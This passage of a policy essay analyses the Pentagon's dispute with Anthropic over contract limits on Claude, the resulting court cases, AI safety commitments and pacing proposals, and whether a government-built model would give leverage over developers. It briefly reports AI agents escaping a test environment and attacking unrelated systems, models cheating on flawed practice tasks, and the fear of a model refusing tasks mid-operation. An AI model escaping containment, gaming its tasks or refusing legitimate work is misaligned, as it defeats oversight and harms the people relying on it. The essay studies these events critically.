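If the Pentagon had no interest in either use, the two limits would have hardly restricted it outside the grey areas. The dispute was therefore largely about who would decide borderline cases, and whether existing law protected Americans well enough.

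Hegseth overstated what the limits could do when he accused Anthropic of trying to "seize veto power" over military operations. The limits existed only in the contract. Anthropic could not see what the military asked Claude or block a forbidden use, and it could have objected to a breach only if it found out about one. The limits were weak as an enforceable commitment, though a written ban might have given a cautious officer or government lawyer grounds to object.

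### The means of pressure

The mildest threat was to end the contract, which put at most $200 million over two years at risk. Amodei accepted that the Pentagon could choose its suppliers and offered to help it switch to another. In *Where things stand with the Department of War* (2026), he promised to keep supplying Claude at nominal cost until the switch was complete. That promise made it cheaper for the Pentagon to leave, so Anthropic gave up some of its own leverage.

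The Defense Production Act lets the president direct private production for national defence. Amodei said the threat to use it was inconsistent with the threat to label Anthropic a "supply chain risk", since the first implied that Claude was essential to national security and the second that its maker was a danger. The two are not strictly contradictory, because an army can depend on a supplier it distrusts, but forcing that supplier to keep delivering would deepen the dependence. Hegseth did not carry out the threat to use the Act. Doing so, like nationalization, would have replaced bargaining with compulsion, and the Pentagon would still have needed an unwilling company to train the next model.

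The Pentagon did its most lasting damage to Anthropic through the supply chain designation, which lets it exclude a supplier from sensitive systems. Congress created one version of the designation in 2010 to deal with adversaries who might sabotage military technology. Hegseth applied the label to Anthropic in early March under two separate laws. Amodei said the government had never before applied it to an American company.

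His announcement on February 27 had barred every company that did business with the military from any commercial activity with Anthropic. A cloud company that sold storage to the army, for example, would have had to stop renting computers to Anthropic. The formal letter a few days later was much narrower, and Amodei told customers that it affected only their use of Claude in Pentagon contracts. By then, many of them were worried, and more than a hundred business customers contacted Anthropic about the government's actions.

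Trump's order to federal agencies took effect almost at once. The Office of Personnel Management blocked Claude the same day, and the Treasury and the State Department also cut ties. A Food and Drug Administration contractor replaced Claude with a competitor's model, although the agency has no military role.

Anthropic estimated that these measures together could reduce its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars. A $2 billion loss would be twenty times the most the Pentagon contract could bring in over a year. A developer that cared only about this year's profit would probably have dropped the two limits. Anthropic told the court that doing so would "erode the very purpose for which our company was founded". It may also have expected to win in court, or to lose staff and customers if it gave in, so its refusal does not show how much it would sacrifice for the limits alone.

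The administration may also have punished Anthropic severely to make the next company less likely to refuse. Before the deadline, a senior official told Axios that the administration would "make sure they pay a price for forcing our hand like this", as Scientific American reported.

### Two courts and two laws

Anthropic sued on March 9 in California and in Washington, D.C., because the two designations rested on different laws. In California, Judge Rita Lin suspended the government's measures on March 26, four weeks after Trump's announcement, and ruled against most of them on August 27.

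Lin found that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for criticizing it in public. Michael wrote the memo justifying Anthropic's designation as a risk after Hegseth had announced the decision, and in it he complained of the company's "increasingly hostile manner through the press". On March 4, the day after Hegseth formally made the designation, Michael emailed Amodei about a new contract and said, "I think we are very close here." Lin thought the email was hard to reconcile with a real fear of sabotage.

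The government also changed its account of the danger. It first argued that Anthropic might switch Claude off during an operation. After Anthropic gave evidence that it cannot reach a model once the military has installed it, the government argued instead that the company might tamper with a future version. Lin noted that the Pentagon and its cloud providers test each new version before using it.

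The federal appeals court in Washington was more sympathetic to the Pentagon, and in April it refused to suspend the second designation while the case continued. The judges weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against interfering with military supplies during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. In an order reprinted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026), they attributed the designation to Anthropic's refusal to accept the Pentagon's terms, whereas Lin attributed it mainly to the company's public criticism.

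On September 25 the appeals court upheld that designation by two votes to one. Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) quotes Judge Gregory Katsas on the "deeply sobering prospect" that an overly constrained model might shut down and make an operation fail. Anthropic's evidence about access doesn't rule this out, because a company could train a model, before delivering it, to refuse certain tasks. But the limits in dispute were contract terms, and the Pentagon could have tested the model for refusals.

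| Measure | Position in November 2026 |
|---|---|
| Designation under the 2010 law | Lin struck it down |
| Designation under a 2018 procurement law | The appeals court upheld it; Anthropic has asked for a rehearing |
| Ban on military contractors dealing with Anthropic | Lin blocked it |
| Order to all federal agencies | Lin blocked agencies from carrying it out |

In its October 13 request for a rehearing, Anthropic argued that the appeals court had given the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, Morse (2026) writes that the full court will probably agree to hear the case because it has reversed three major pro-executive rulings since 2018.

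Neither court has required the Pentagon to buy Claude. Lin wrote that the Pentagon is free to choose its supplier, so even a complete victory for Anthropic would not restore the contract or the two limits.

### How easily the Pentagon replaced Claude

The Pentagon did not need to threaten to build a public model because it could turn to other private companies. GenAI.mil already offered Google's Gemini and OpenAI's ChatGPT, and Hegseth had announced in January that xAI's Grok would join them. OpenAI announced another deal with the Pentagon within hours of Trump's ban, and more companies had followed by May.

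OpenAI and the Pentagon reportedly agreed on a "safety layer" instead of the constraints Anthropic had sought. In a leaked message to staff, Amodei dismissed this as "safety theater". He later apologized for the message's tone, and he had an interest in criticizing a competitor's deal. A technical safeguard could protect people better than Anthropic's clauses because it could block a request, but that depends on which uses it covers and who can switch it off.

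Replacing Claude took longer than signing contracts with its competitors. Until shortly before the designation, Claude was the only AI system that could run in the Pentagon's classified cloud, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Notifies Lawmakers Anthropic Is a Supply-Chain Risk* (2026). In early March the Pentagon told its staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days, or by early September.

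By September 10 the Pentagon's technology chief had confirmed that 90 percent of the classified AI work had moved off Anthropic's models, according to Constantin's *Top Pentagon official dismisses viral AI warning from an Anthropic researcher* (2026). Vincent reported in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (2026) that the rest would follow within weeks. By early October the Pentagon had stopped using Claude, including in Palantir's Maven Smart System. The move took about seven months, but that does not show that the new models do the work equally well.

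The Pentagon's alternative was therefore much weaker on the day of the deadline than it was in October. The United States went to war with Iran just after the ban, and a supplier willing to withdraw at once could have caused serious trouble. Anthropic had ruled out doing so, and Trump threatened the company with "major civil and criminal consequences" if it did not help during the transition.

The government also still wanted Anthropic's best model. After the company announced Mythos in April, White House officials met Amodei to discuss working together. According to news reports cited in Lin's order, NASA and the National Security Agency, which is part of the Pentagon, were starting to use the model. This fits the outside-option principle, because other suppliers could take over most of Claude's work, but in the spring nobody else offered a model as good at finding software flaws.

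### Who should set the limits

The Pentagon used its bargaining power to push for fewer safety restrictions, whereas proposals for public AI often assume that a government with more bargaining power will use it to obtain more safety. Anthropic agreed to drop most restrictions during ordinary contract talks but conceded nothing more under threat. The military now uses models from companies that did not insist on the same two limits.

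With a public model, the government would have written the usage rules itself, and no supplier could have refused to change them.

The Pentagon's supporters reply that elected governments should set such limits. In its statement on the designation, reported by Fortune (2026), the Pentagon rejected any attempt by a supplier to "insert itself into the chain of command". In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (2026), Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank aligned with Trump, argues that a company may criticize the government and decline its business, but that a supplier of critical technology creates uncertainty for the military if it keeps control over lawful uses.

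This argument is serious because voters can remove a president but not Amodei, and another company could use the same power to block a military operation that most citizens support. Anyone who wants governments to demand safety tests from AI developers also relies on the principle that public authorities may set terms for private companies.

Amodei agreed that military decisions belong to the Pentagon, but he did not think this obliged Anthropic to sell a product for every lawful use. His position is easier to defend when the buyer has other suppliers. While Claude was the only model in the classified cloud, Anthropic's refusal limited what the military could do with AI there, whatever the company intended. Once competitors arrived, the refusal mainly limited Anthropic's own involvement.

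The argument from democracy also does not settle which part of an elected government should decide. Hegseth imposed the "any lawful use" clause by memo. Congress could pass a law expressly allowing or forbidding AI-assisted surveillance using purchased data, which would bind the Pentagon whichever model it used. Amodei complained that the law had not caught up with the technology, and a private contract is a poor substitute for updating the law.

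### When one willing supplier is enough

Anthropic's limits stopped protecting anyone from military misuse of AI once the Pentagon could do the same work with another model. Suppose five companies can supply a suitable model, and each has an independent 70 percent chance of insisting on a particular limit. The Pentagon can avoid the limit unless all five insist on it, and the chance of that is about 17 percent. If seeing Anthropic punished lowers each company's chance of insisting to 50 percent, the chance that all five do falls to about 3 percent.

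The companies' decisions are not entirely independent, and their employees can influence them. Employees of OpenAI and Google, acting in a personal capacity, filed a brief supporting Anthropic in the Washington case. If enough of them refused to work on unrestricted military models, their employers might insist on limits too. But trade associations representing government contractors told Lin that their members feared being treated like Anthropic, and that fear would discourage companies from insisting on limits.

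A safety promise that a government wins from one developer has the same weakness. If Anthropic agreed to hold back a model for three months of outside testing and OpenAI did not, customers in a hurry could go to OpenAI. Anthropic would then have a reason to ask to be released from its promise, and the public would gain little from the delay.

Hegseth avoided this problem by putting the same clause into every AI contract. A government that wanted outside testing could require it in every contract too, so that no supplier could win its business by refusing. The requirement would not bind developers that didn't sell to the government, and agencies would be tempted to make an exception whenever the best model came from a company that would not sign.

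## Safety commitments and the effects of a public rival

A government could require outside testing in every AI contract, which is among the less burdensome safety promises it might ask for. It might also ask a developer to protect its models from theft, report accidents, forbid certain uses, and stop at agreed levels of capability.

| Request | Main cost to the developer | How a breach might come to light |
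|---|---|---|
| Outside testing before release | Staff time and some weeks of delay | The testers never receive the model |
| Protecting the weights, or trained parameters, from theft | Vetting, isolated computers, slower research | Audits and staged break-ins |
| Reporting incidents | Bad publicity and possible lawsuits | Victims or employees speak up |
| Limits on certain uses | Lost customers | Monitoring, where the developer can see requests |
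| A pause at a set threshold | Lost sales and perhaps a lost lead | Records of computing use, or evaluators inside the company |

Theft of model weights is especially hard to notice because the thief copies them and leaves the originals in place. In 2024, Belfield wrote that no AI company met the third of five security levels defined by the research organization RAND, the level likely to stop criminal gangs and disloyal employees.

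A promise to test before release also does not cover models that a company uses only internally. According to thezvi's *Anthropic Risk Report*, Anthropic's August 2026 report covered an unreleased "Model 2" that scored 62.8 percent on a test of how well it could substitute for the company's researchers, compared with 50.3 percent for Mythos 5. A release rule would therefore not have covered the model most likely to speed up AI research.

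### What developers already have to do

Several laws and agreements already cover parts of this list.

| Source of the duty | What it requires | Consequence of a breach |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Assess and reduce serious risks, secure the model, report serious incidents | Fines of up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover; the AI Office can order a model off the market |
| California's SB 53 | Publish a safety framework and follow it; report critical incidents, usually within 15 days | Up to $1 million per violation |
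| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Similar duties, with incident reports within 72 hours | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million for later violations |
| Agreements with the American and British testing institutes | Give the institutes access to models | None in law |
| Companies' own frameworks | Whatever the company has promised | None, unless a law such as SB 53 applies |

The EU's AI Act is the strongest of these. Its duties for general-purpose models began in August 2025, and a voluntary code of practice explains how to meet them. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google signed the code, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused. The Act still applies to Meta, which has to show that it complies in some other way.

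The AI Office has been able to enforce these duties since August 2, 2026. LaCasse reported that some of its officials thought in April that it was understaffed and lacked the authority to deal with a major crisis. By early December, no fine or withdrawal order against a frontier developer was publicly known, though four months is a short time for a regulator to build a case.

SB 53 makes a company's voluntary framework enforceable, but the company still writes the framework and can change it if it publishes its reasons. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of releasing a coding model without safeguards that its framework required. OpenAI replied that the wording was ambiguous and the requirement did not apply. No penalty is publicly known. Even the maximum would have been small relative to a frontier developer's spending. Anthropic spent about $1 million on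 computing every thirteen minutes in the third quarter of 2026.

Safety frameworks give outsiders something specific to check. According to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, developers use them to name in advance the capabilities that would be too dangerous without adequate safeguards, such as helping a novice make a biological weapon. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed part of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report. Anthropic answered more than two dozen of METR's questions, according to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, and the risk report relied heavily on evidence that the public could not see. The review was serious, but Anthropic could decline the next one. In February 2026, Anthropic also dropped an earlier promise not to train more capable models unless it could guarantee adequate safeguards in advance.

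On September 29, 2026, President Trump and six AI companies signed an accord on "super intelligence". It commits the companies to internal controls, audits and board oversight, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026). *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (webindia123, 2026) describes it as morally binding, and it creates no legal rules, according to *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord* (Kanchwala). Basu summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves" (*Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, 2026).

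### The developers' proposals for pacing

Developers have begun to propose limits on how fast AI improves. In September, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) argued for slowing down because AI was increasingly building its own successors and a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked computer systems unrelated to their task. Anthropic promised to give outside evaluators the same kind of access that employees have, as some bank supervisors have at banks. In November, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) outlined a law that would require risk assessments, audits and embedded evaluators, and set speed limits to prevent AI from improving itself without human involvement.

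In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), proposed basing such limits on perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. If a model typically gives the correct next word a one-in-eight chance, its perplexity is 8. A lower perplexity means better prediction. Developers would agree not to go below a certain perplexity until they could understand and monitor their models well enough.

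On November 30, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman called on all developers to accept shared limits. OpenAI had paused training and testing of its most capable models in September after an agent escaped from its test environment, and they said this had come "at a real competitive cost". Constantin (2026) points out in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that their post did not say where the first limit should be, who would check it, or what would happen to a company that broke it. A government cannot enforce the limits until someone settles those points.

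Four days later, Anthropic's chief science officer replied in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). Kaplan welcomed the idea but objected that perplexity doesn't capture the effects of reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which a model practises tasks and gets rewards for success. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 predicted text better than its o3 model but scored 137 on a combined measure of ability, against 149 for o3, so a perplexity limit would have stopped the less capable model first. According to 凤凰网科技's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), Kaplan also warned that a limit on the first stage of training would push companies to do more reinforcement learning, and that flawed practice tasks had contributed to some recent incidents.

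Perplexity is also easy to manipulate. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) note in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* that a company could surely build an extremely capable model that never used the letter Z. Such a model would predict ordinary text badly, so it would look weaker than it was. They still think a perplexity limit would be better than nothing.

A limit on computing may be easier to check. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Dean and Larsen (2026) propose that each company log what it uses its chips for and that an auditor verify the totals. They judge that a company determined to cheat could get around simple logs, but that extra measures could keep the error to about 6 percent. They roughly estimate that a 15 percent cap, starting in January 2027, on the share of computing that goes to making models more capable would delay an "intelligence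 explosion" by about a year.

A company could still relabel its research. In *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, Westover and Sheffield (2026) therefore prefer a definition of capability research that includes some harmless work over one that misses work that matters.

In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) questions whether the industry should set its own pace, particularly when the leading company makes the proposal. A leader does stand to gain from a rule that keeps everyone in their current positions. But that is a reason to have someone else set and check the limit, and Amodei asks for legislation in his November outline.

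### Promises made under threat of a law

A government can obtain voluntary promises without a public model by threatening to legislate. The economists Kathleen Segerson and Thomas Miceli modelled this in *Voluntary Environmental Agreements: Good or Bad News for Environmental Protection?* (1998). In their analysis, a company accepts a voluntary agreement if it costs no more than the law's cost multiplied by the chance that the law passes. The government accepts if it gets at least as much as it could expect from trying to pass the law.

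Suppose a testing law would cost a developer $300 million a year and has a 40 percent chance of passing. The developer will then spend up to $120 million a year to avoid it. If choosing its own methods makes the same testing 20 percent cheaper, $120 million pays for half of what the law would have required. If the government refuses to deal, it can expect, on average, 40 percent of the law's testing. Both sides therefore gain from any agreement that delivers between 40 and 50 percent of that testing, though the public gets much less than the law would have required.

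Studies of actual agreements suggest modest results. In 1991 the US Environmental Protection Agency asked companies to halve their releases of 17 toxic chemicals by 1995. Madhu Khanna and Lisa Damon (1999) found that chemical companies that joined the programme cut their releases significantly. Shanti Gamper-Rabindran (2006) excluded two chemicals that a law was already phasing out and found no such benefit in several important industries. Andrew King and Michael Lenox (2000) found that members of Responsible Care, a chemical industry programme that then had no real penalties, improved more slowly than companies outside it.

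In 2023, leading AI developers made voluntary commitments to the White House. Jennifer Wang and colleagues (2025) scored 16 companies on what they had publicly disclosed about keeping them. The companies averaged about half of the possible points overall, and only 17 percent for protecting model weights. Companies may do more than they disclose, especially on security, but outsiders cannot verify whether they do.

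Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that the White House was considering whether to turn the September accord into binding regulation. This makes the accord similar to the agreements in Segerson and Miceli's model. Trump's later opposition to strong rules will have made developers think regulation was less likely, and so reduced what they would give up to avoid it.

Governments can also offer developers incentives to make safety commitments. Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, proposes that developers who accept oversight from government-approved private bodies be protected from lawsuits over what their users do. Governments can offer this protection without threatening developers, but it gives little incentive to a developer that does not expect to be sued.

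### When a threat to build adds something

In the example above, suppose the government also threatens to build a public model. If the developer sees a 5 percent chance of losing $1 billion a year to that model, it would spend up to $50 million more to avoid the threat, or $170 million in total. That would cover about 71 percent of the law's testing.

The project could also make the law less likely, because legislators may think they have already dealt with the problem or may not want to burden their own model. If the chance of a law fell from 40 to 25 percent, the two threats together would be worth $125 million, hardly more than the threat of the law alone.

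A threat to build a public model is therefore most useful where legislation is blocked but money is available, or where a small country has little hope of regulating a foreign company's research. It adds least in the European Union, which already has a law. Even there, a public model could make the law easier to enforce. The AI Office would hesitate to withdraw a model that hospitals depended on, and developers know this. If the hospitals could switch to a public model for a few months, the threat of withdrawal would be more credible.

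### How a public rival could make AI less safe

Some people who worry about AI safety would rather governments did not build models, because they fear that another developer would intensify the race. In *Racing to the precipice* (2016), Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman modelled several teams that can each move faster by skipping precautions. They found that extra teams can increase the danger, particularly when taking risks helps a team more than skill does. The danger also increases when teams know more about each other's abilities.

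A leading developer that is six months ahead of its nearest rival can spend four months on testing and still release first. If a public project comes within two months of it, the developer would lose its lead by testing for that long. An extra developer also makes a pacing agreement harder to keep. If each developer independently has a 90 percent chance of complying, the chance that all of them comply is 59 percent with five developers and 53 percent with six.

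This argument assumes that the public project is close to the frontier and trying to overtake. It applies to Leicht's $500 billion plan, but hardly to Switzerland's Apertus, which no frontier developer needs to outrun. A government could also tell its developer to stay behind the frontier. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead et al., 2026) argues that slowing American companies would also slow Chinese ones, which would have weaker models to learn from and less to steal. A public follower that built on other companies' models would slow down in the same way. But a model that stays far behind puts little pressure on OpenAI or Anthropic, so the race objection applies most to the public projects that would provide the most bargaining leverage.

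Publishing the weights creates a separate danger because, as Ball notes, anyone who has them can often remove a model's safeguards with little computing power. The danger is small for a model like Apertus, since better ones are already free to download. It would be greater for EUROPA, which the European Commission wants to be both open-source and at the forefront of AI. If the project reaches both goals, it will put frontier capabilities beyond anyone's control. The Commission could avoid this by releasing the weights only after testing, or by offering the most capable version as a service.

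A state that builds models competes with the companies it regulates. It might treat them harshly to help its own model or, more probably, excuse its own model from rules that they must follow. *When Governments Regulate Governments* (David Konisky and Manuel Teodoro, 2016) compared public and private power plants and water utilities in the United States. The public ones broke clean air and drinking water laws more often and were less likely to be penalized. The usual remedy is to give the two jobs to separate agencies, as Congress did in 1974 when it split up the Atomic Energy Commission, which had both promoted and regulated nuclear power.

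The evidence on security is less clear. Critics can point to the breach of the US Office of Personnel Management, discovered in 2015, in which hackers stole the records of more than 20 million people. But private developers were not well protected in 2024 either. Belfield argues that a joint project of governments and companies could be more secure because it could concentrate the largest training runs at a few heavily guarded sites. This probably holds for a project run like a weapons laboratory but not for one spread across twenty universities.

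### How a public developer could help

Supporters reply that a government that has trained models will regulate them better. Kaplan's remark about flawed practice tasks illustrates this. A tester who sees only the finished model may find that it cheats, but someone who has designed such tasks would know to ask which ones rewarded cheating. In *Radical Optionality*, Winter and Bullock argue that governments should build expertise before deciding how strictly to regulate, because it would be too late to start once the risks are obvious.

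Their main recommendations, however, are reporting rules, whistleblower protections and the ability to test models, none of which requires a public model. A government that wanted experience training models could add a small team to a testing institute like Britain's.

A public developer could also publish what its safety work costs, which would provide a benchmark for companies' costs, provided that its model needs similar safeguards. Companies can provide some of this evidence themselves. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* includes figures on how the company divides its computing, and Anthropic plans to let outside evaluators monitor these figures.

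The case for a supplier without a profit motive is weaker. Lost sales were part of the cost of OpenAI's September pause, and a public developer would not lose sales by delaying a release. But governments have deadlines to meet and reputations to protect. The publicly owned utilities that Konisky and Teodoro studied had no profit motive, and neither did NASA when it launched the space shuttle Challenger in 1986 after engineers at its contractor had warned against it.

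On this evidence, a public testing institute offers most of the safety benefits of a public model with fewer of the dangers. A public model mainly adds a fallback, which matters if the government wants to make demands that a developer might refuse.

### A draft clause

A government could combine the two in a law with a trigger, like those proposed for American health insurance. The draft below is for a middle power whose agencies already buy frontier models. The amounts are illustrative.

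1. By March 1, 2028, frontier developers may sign a safety contract with the national Testing Institute. The contract gives the Institute thirty days with each new model before the developer releases it or uses it widely in its own research. It also requires incident reports within 72 hours and yearly audits of security and computing use. A developer in breach pays $1 million a day.
2. After that date, agencies may buy frontier models only from developers with a contract. Only the Panel may grant exceptions.
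3. The trigger is met if, on March 1 of any year, fewer than two developers have a contract in force, or if those that do receive less than half of public spending on frontier models.
4. A Panel of three judges whether the trigger is met, and publishes its finding within sixty days. The national audit office appoints its members for six years. None may work for a developer or for the public model. An appeal does not delay the money.
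5. The treasury places $1.5 billion in a separate fund. The project may spend $150 million at once on staff, tests and reserved computing time. If the trigger is met, it receives the rest within thirty days, and agencies move a quarter of their spending on frontier models to the public model within two years.
6. The public model must pass the Institute's tests. The project may not publish its weights without the Institute's consent.
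7. If a foreign government blocks access, the developer keeps its contract for ninety days, provided that it reports the order within a day and keeps its previous model available.
8. The clause ends in 2034, or earlier if a law places the same duties on every developer and the Panel confirms that a regulator has completed a full round of inspections. The project keeps its staff until the last safety contract expires.

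The trigger counts contracts and spending because an auditor can verify both. A trigger based on what models can do would invite disputes because the relevant abilities are getting harder to measure, as *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports. The clause applies to companies rather than to models for a similar reason. Ball points out that many earlier rules based on model size failed to cover the first reasoning models, which gained their abilities in later training.

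Because signatories must receive half of public spending, two minor suppliers cannot keep the state out of the market by signing, as they could have under Colorado's first bill. The draft does not ask developers to pause, because a single middle power buys too little to make them agree. Forcing a pause would take an international agreement or a law in the developer's own country.

A developer decides whether to sign by the same comparison of its expected loss, p × L, with the cost of the promise. Suppose the largest supplier sells the government $800 million worth of AI a year. Losing a quarter of those sales for four years would cost it $800 million. The contract would cost it $60 million a year beyond what other laws already require, or $240 million over four years. Without the clause, the supplier sees a 25 percent chance that the government would go ahead with the public model and a 60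 percent chance that the model would be usable. Its expected loss is $120 million, less than the cost of the contract, so it refuses. With the clause, the money is already set aside, which raises the chance that the government goes ahead to 90 percent and the expected loss to $432 million. The supplier then signs if it expects another large supplier to sign too.

If the developer thinks the public model has only a 30 percent chance of being usable, its expected loss is $216 million and it refuses again. The first $150 million therefore has to pay for engineers good enough to raise that estimate before March 2028.
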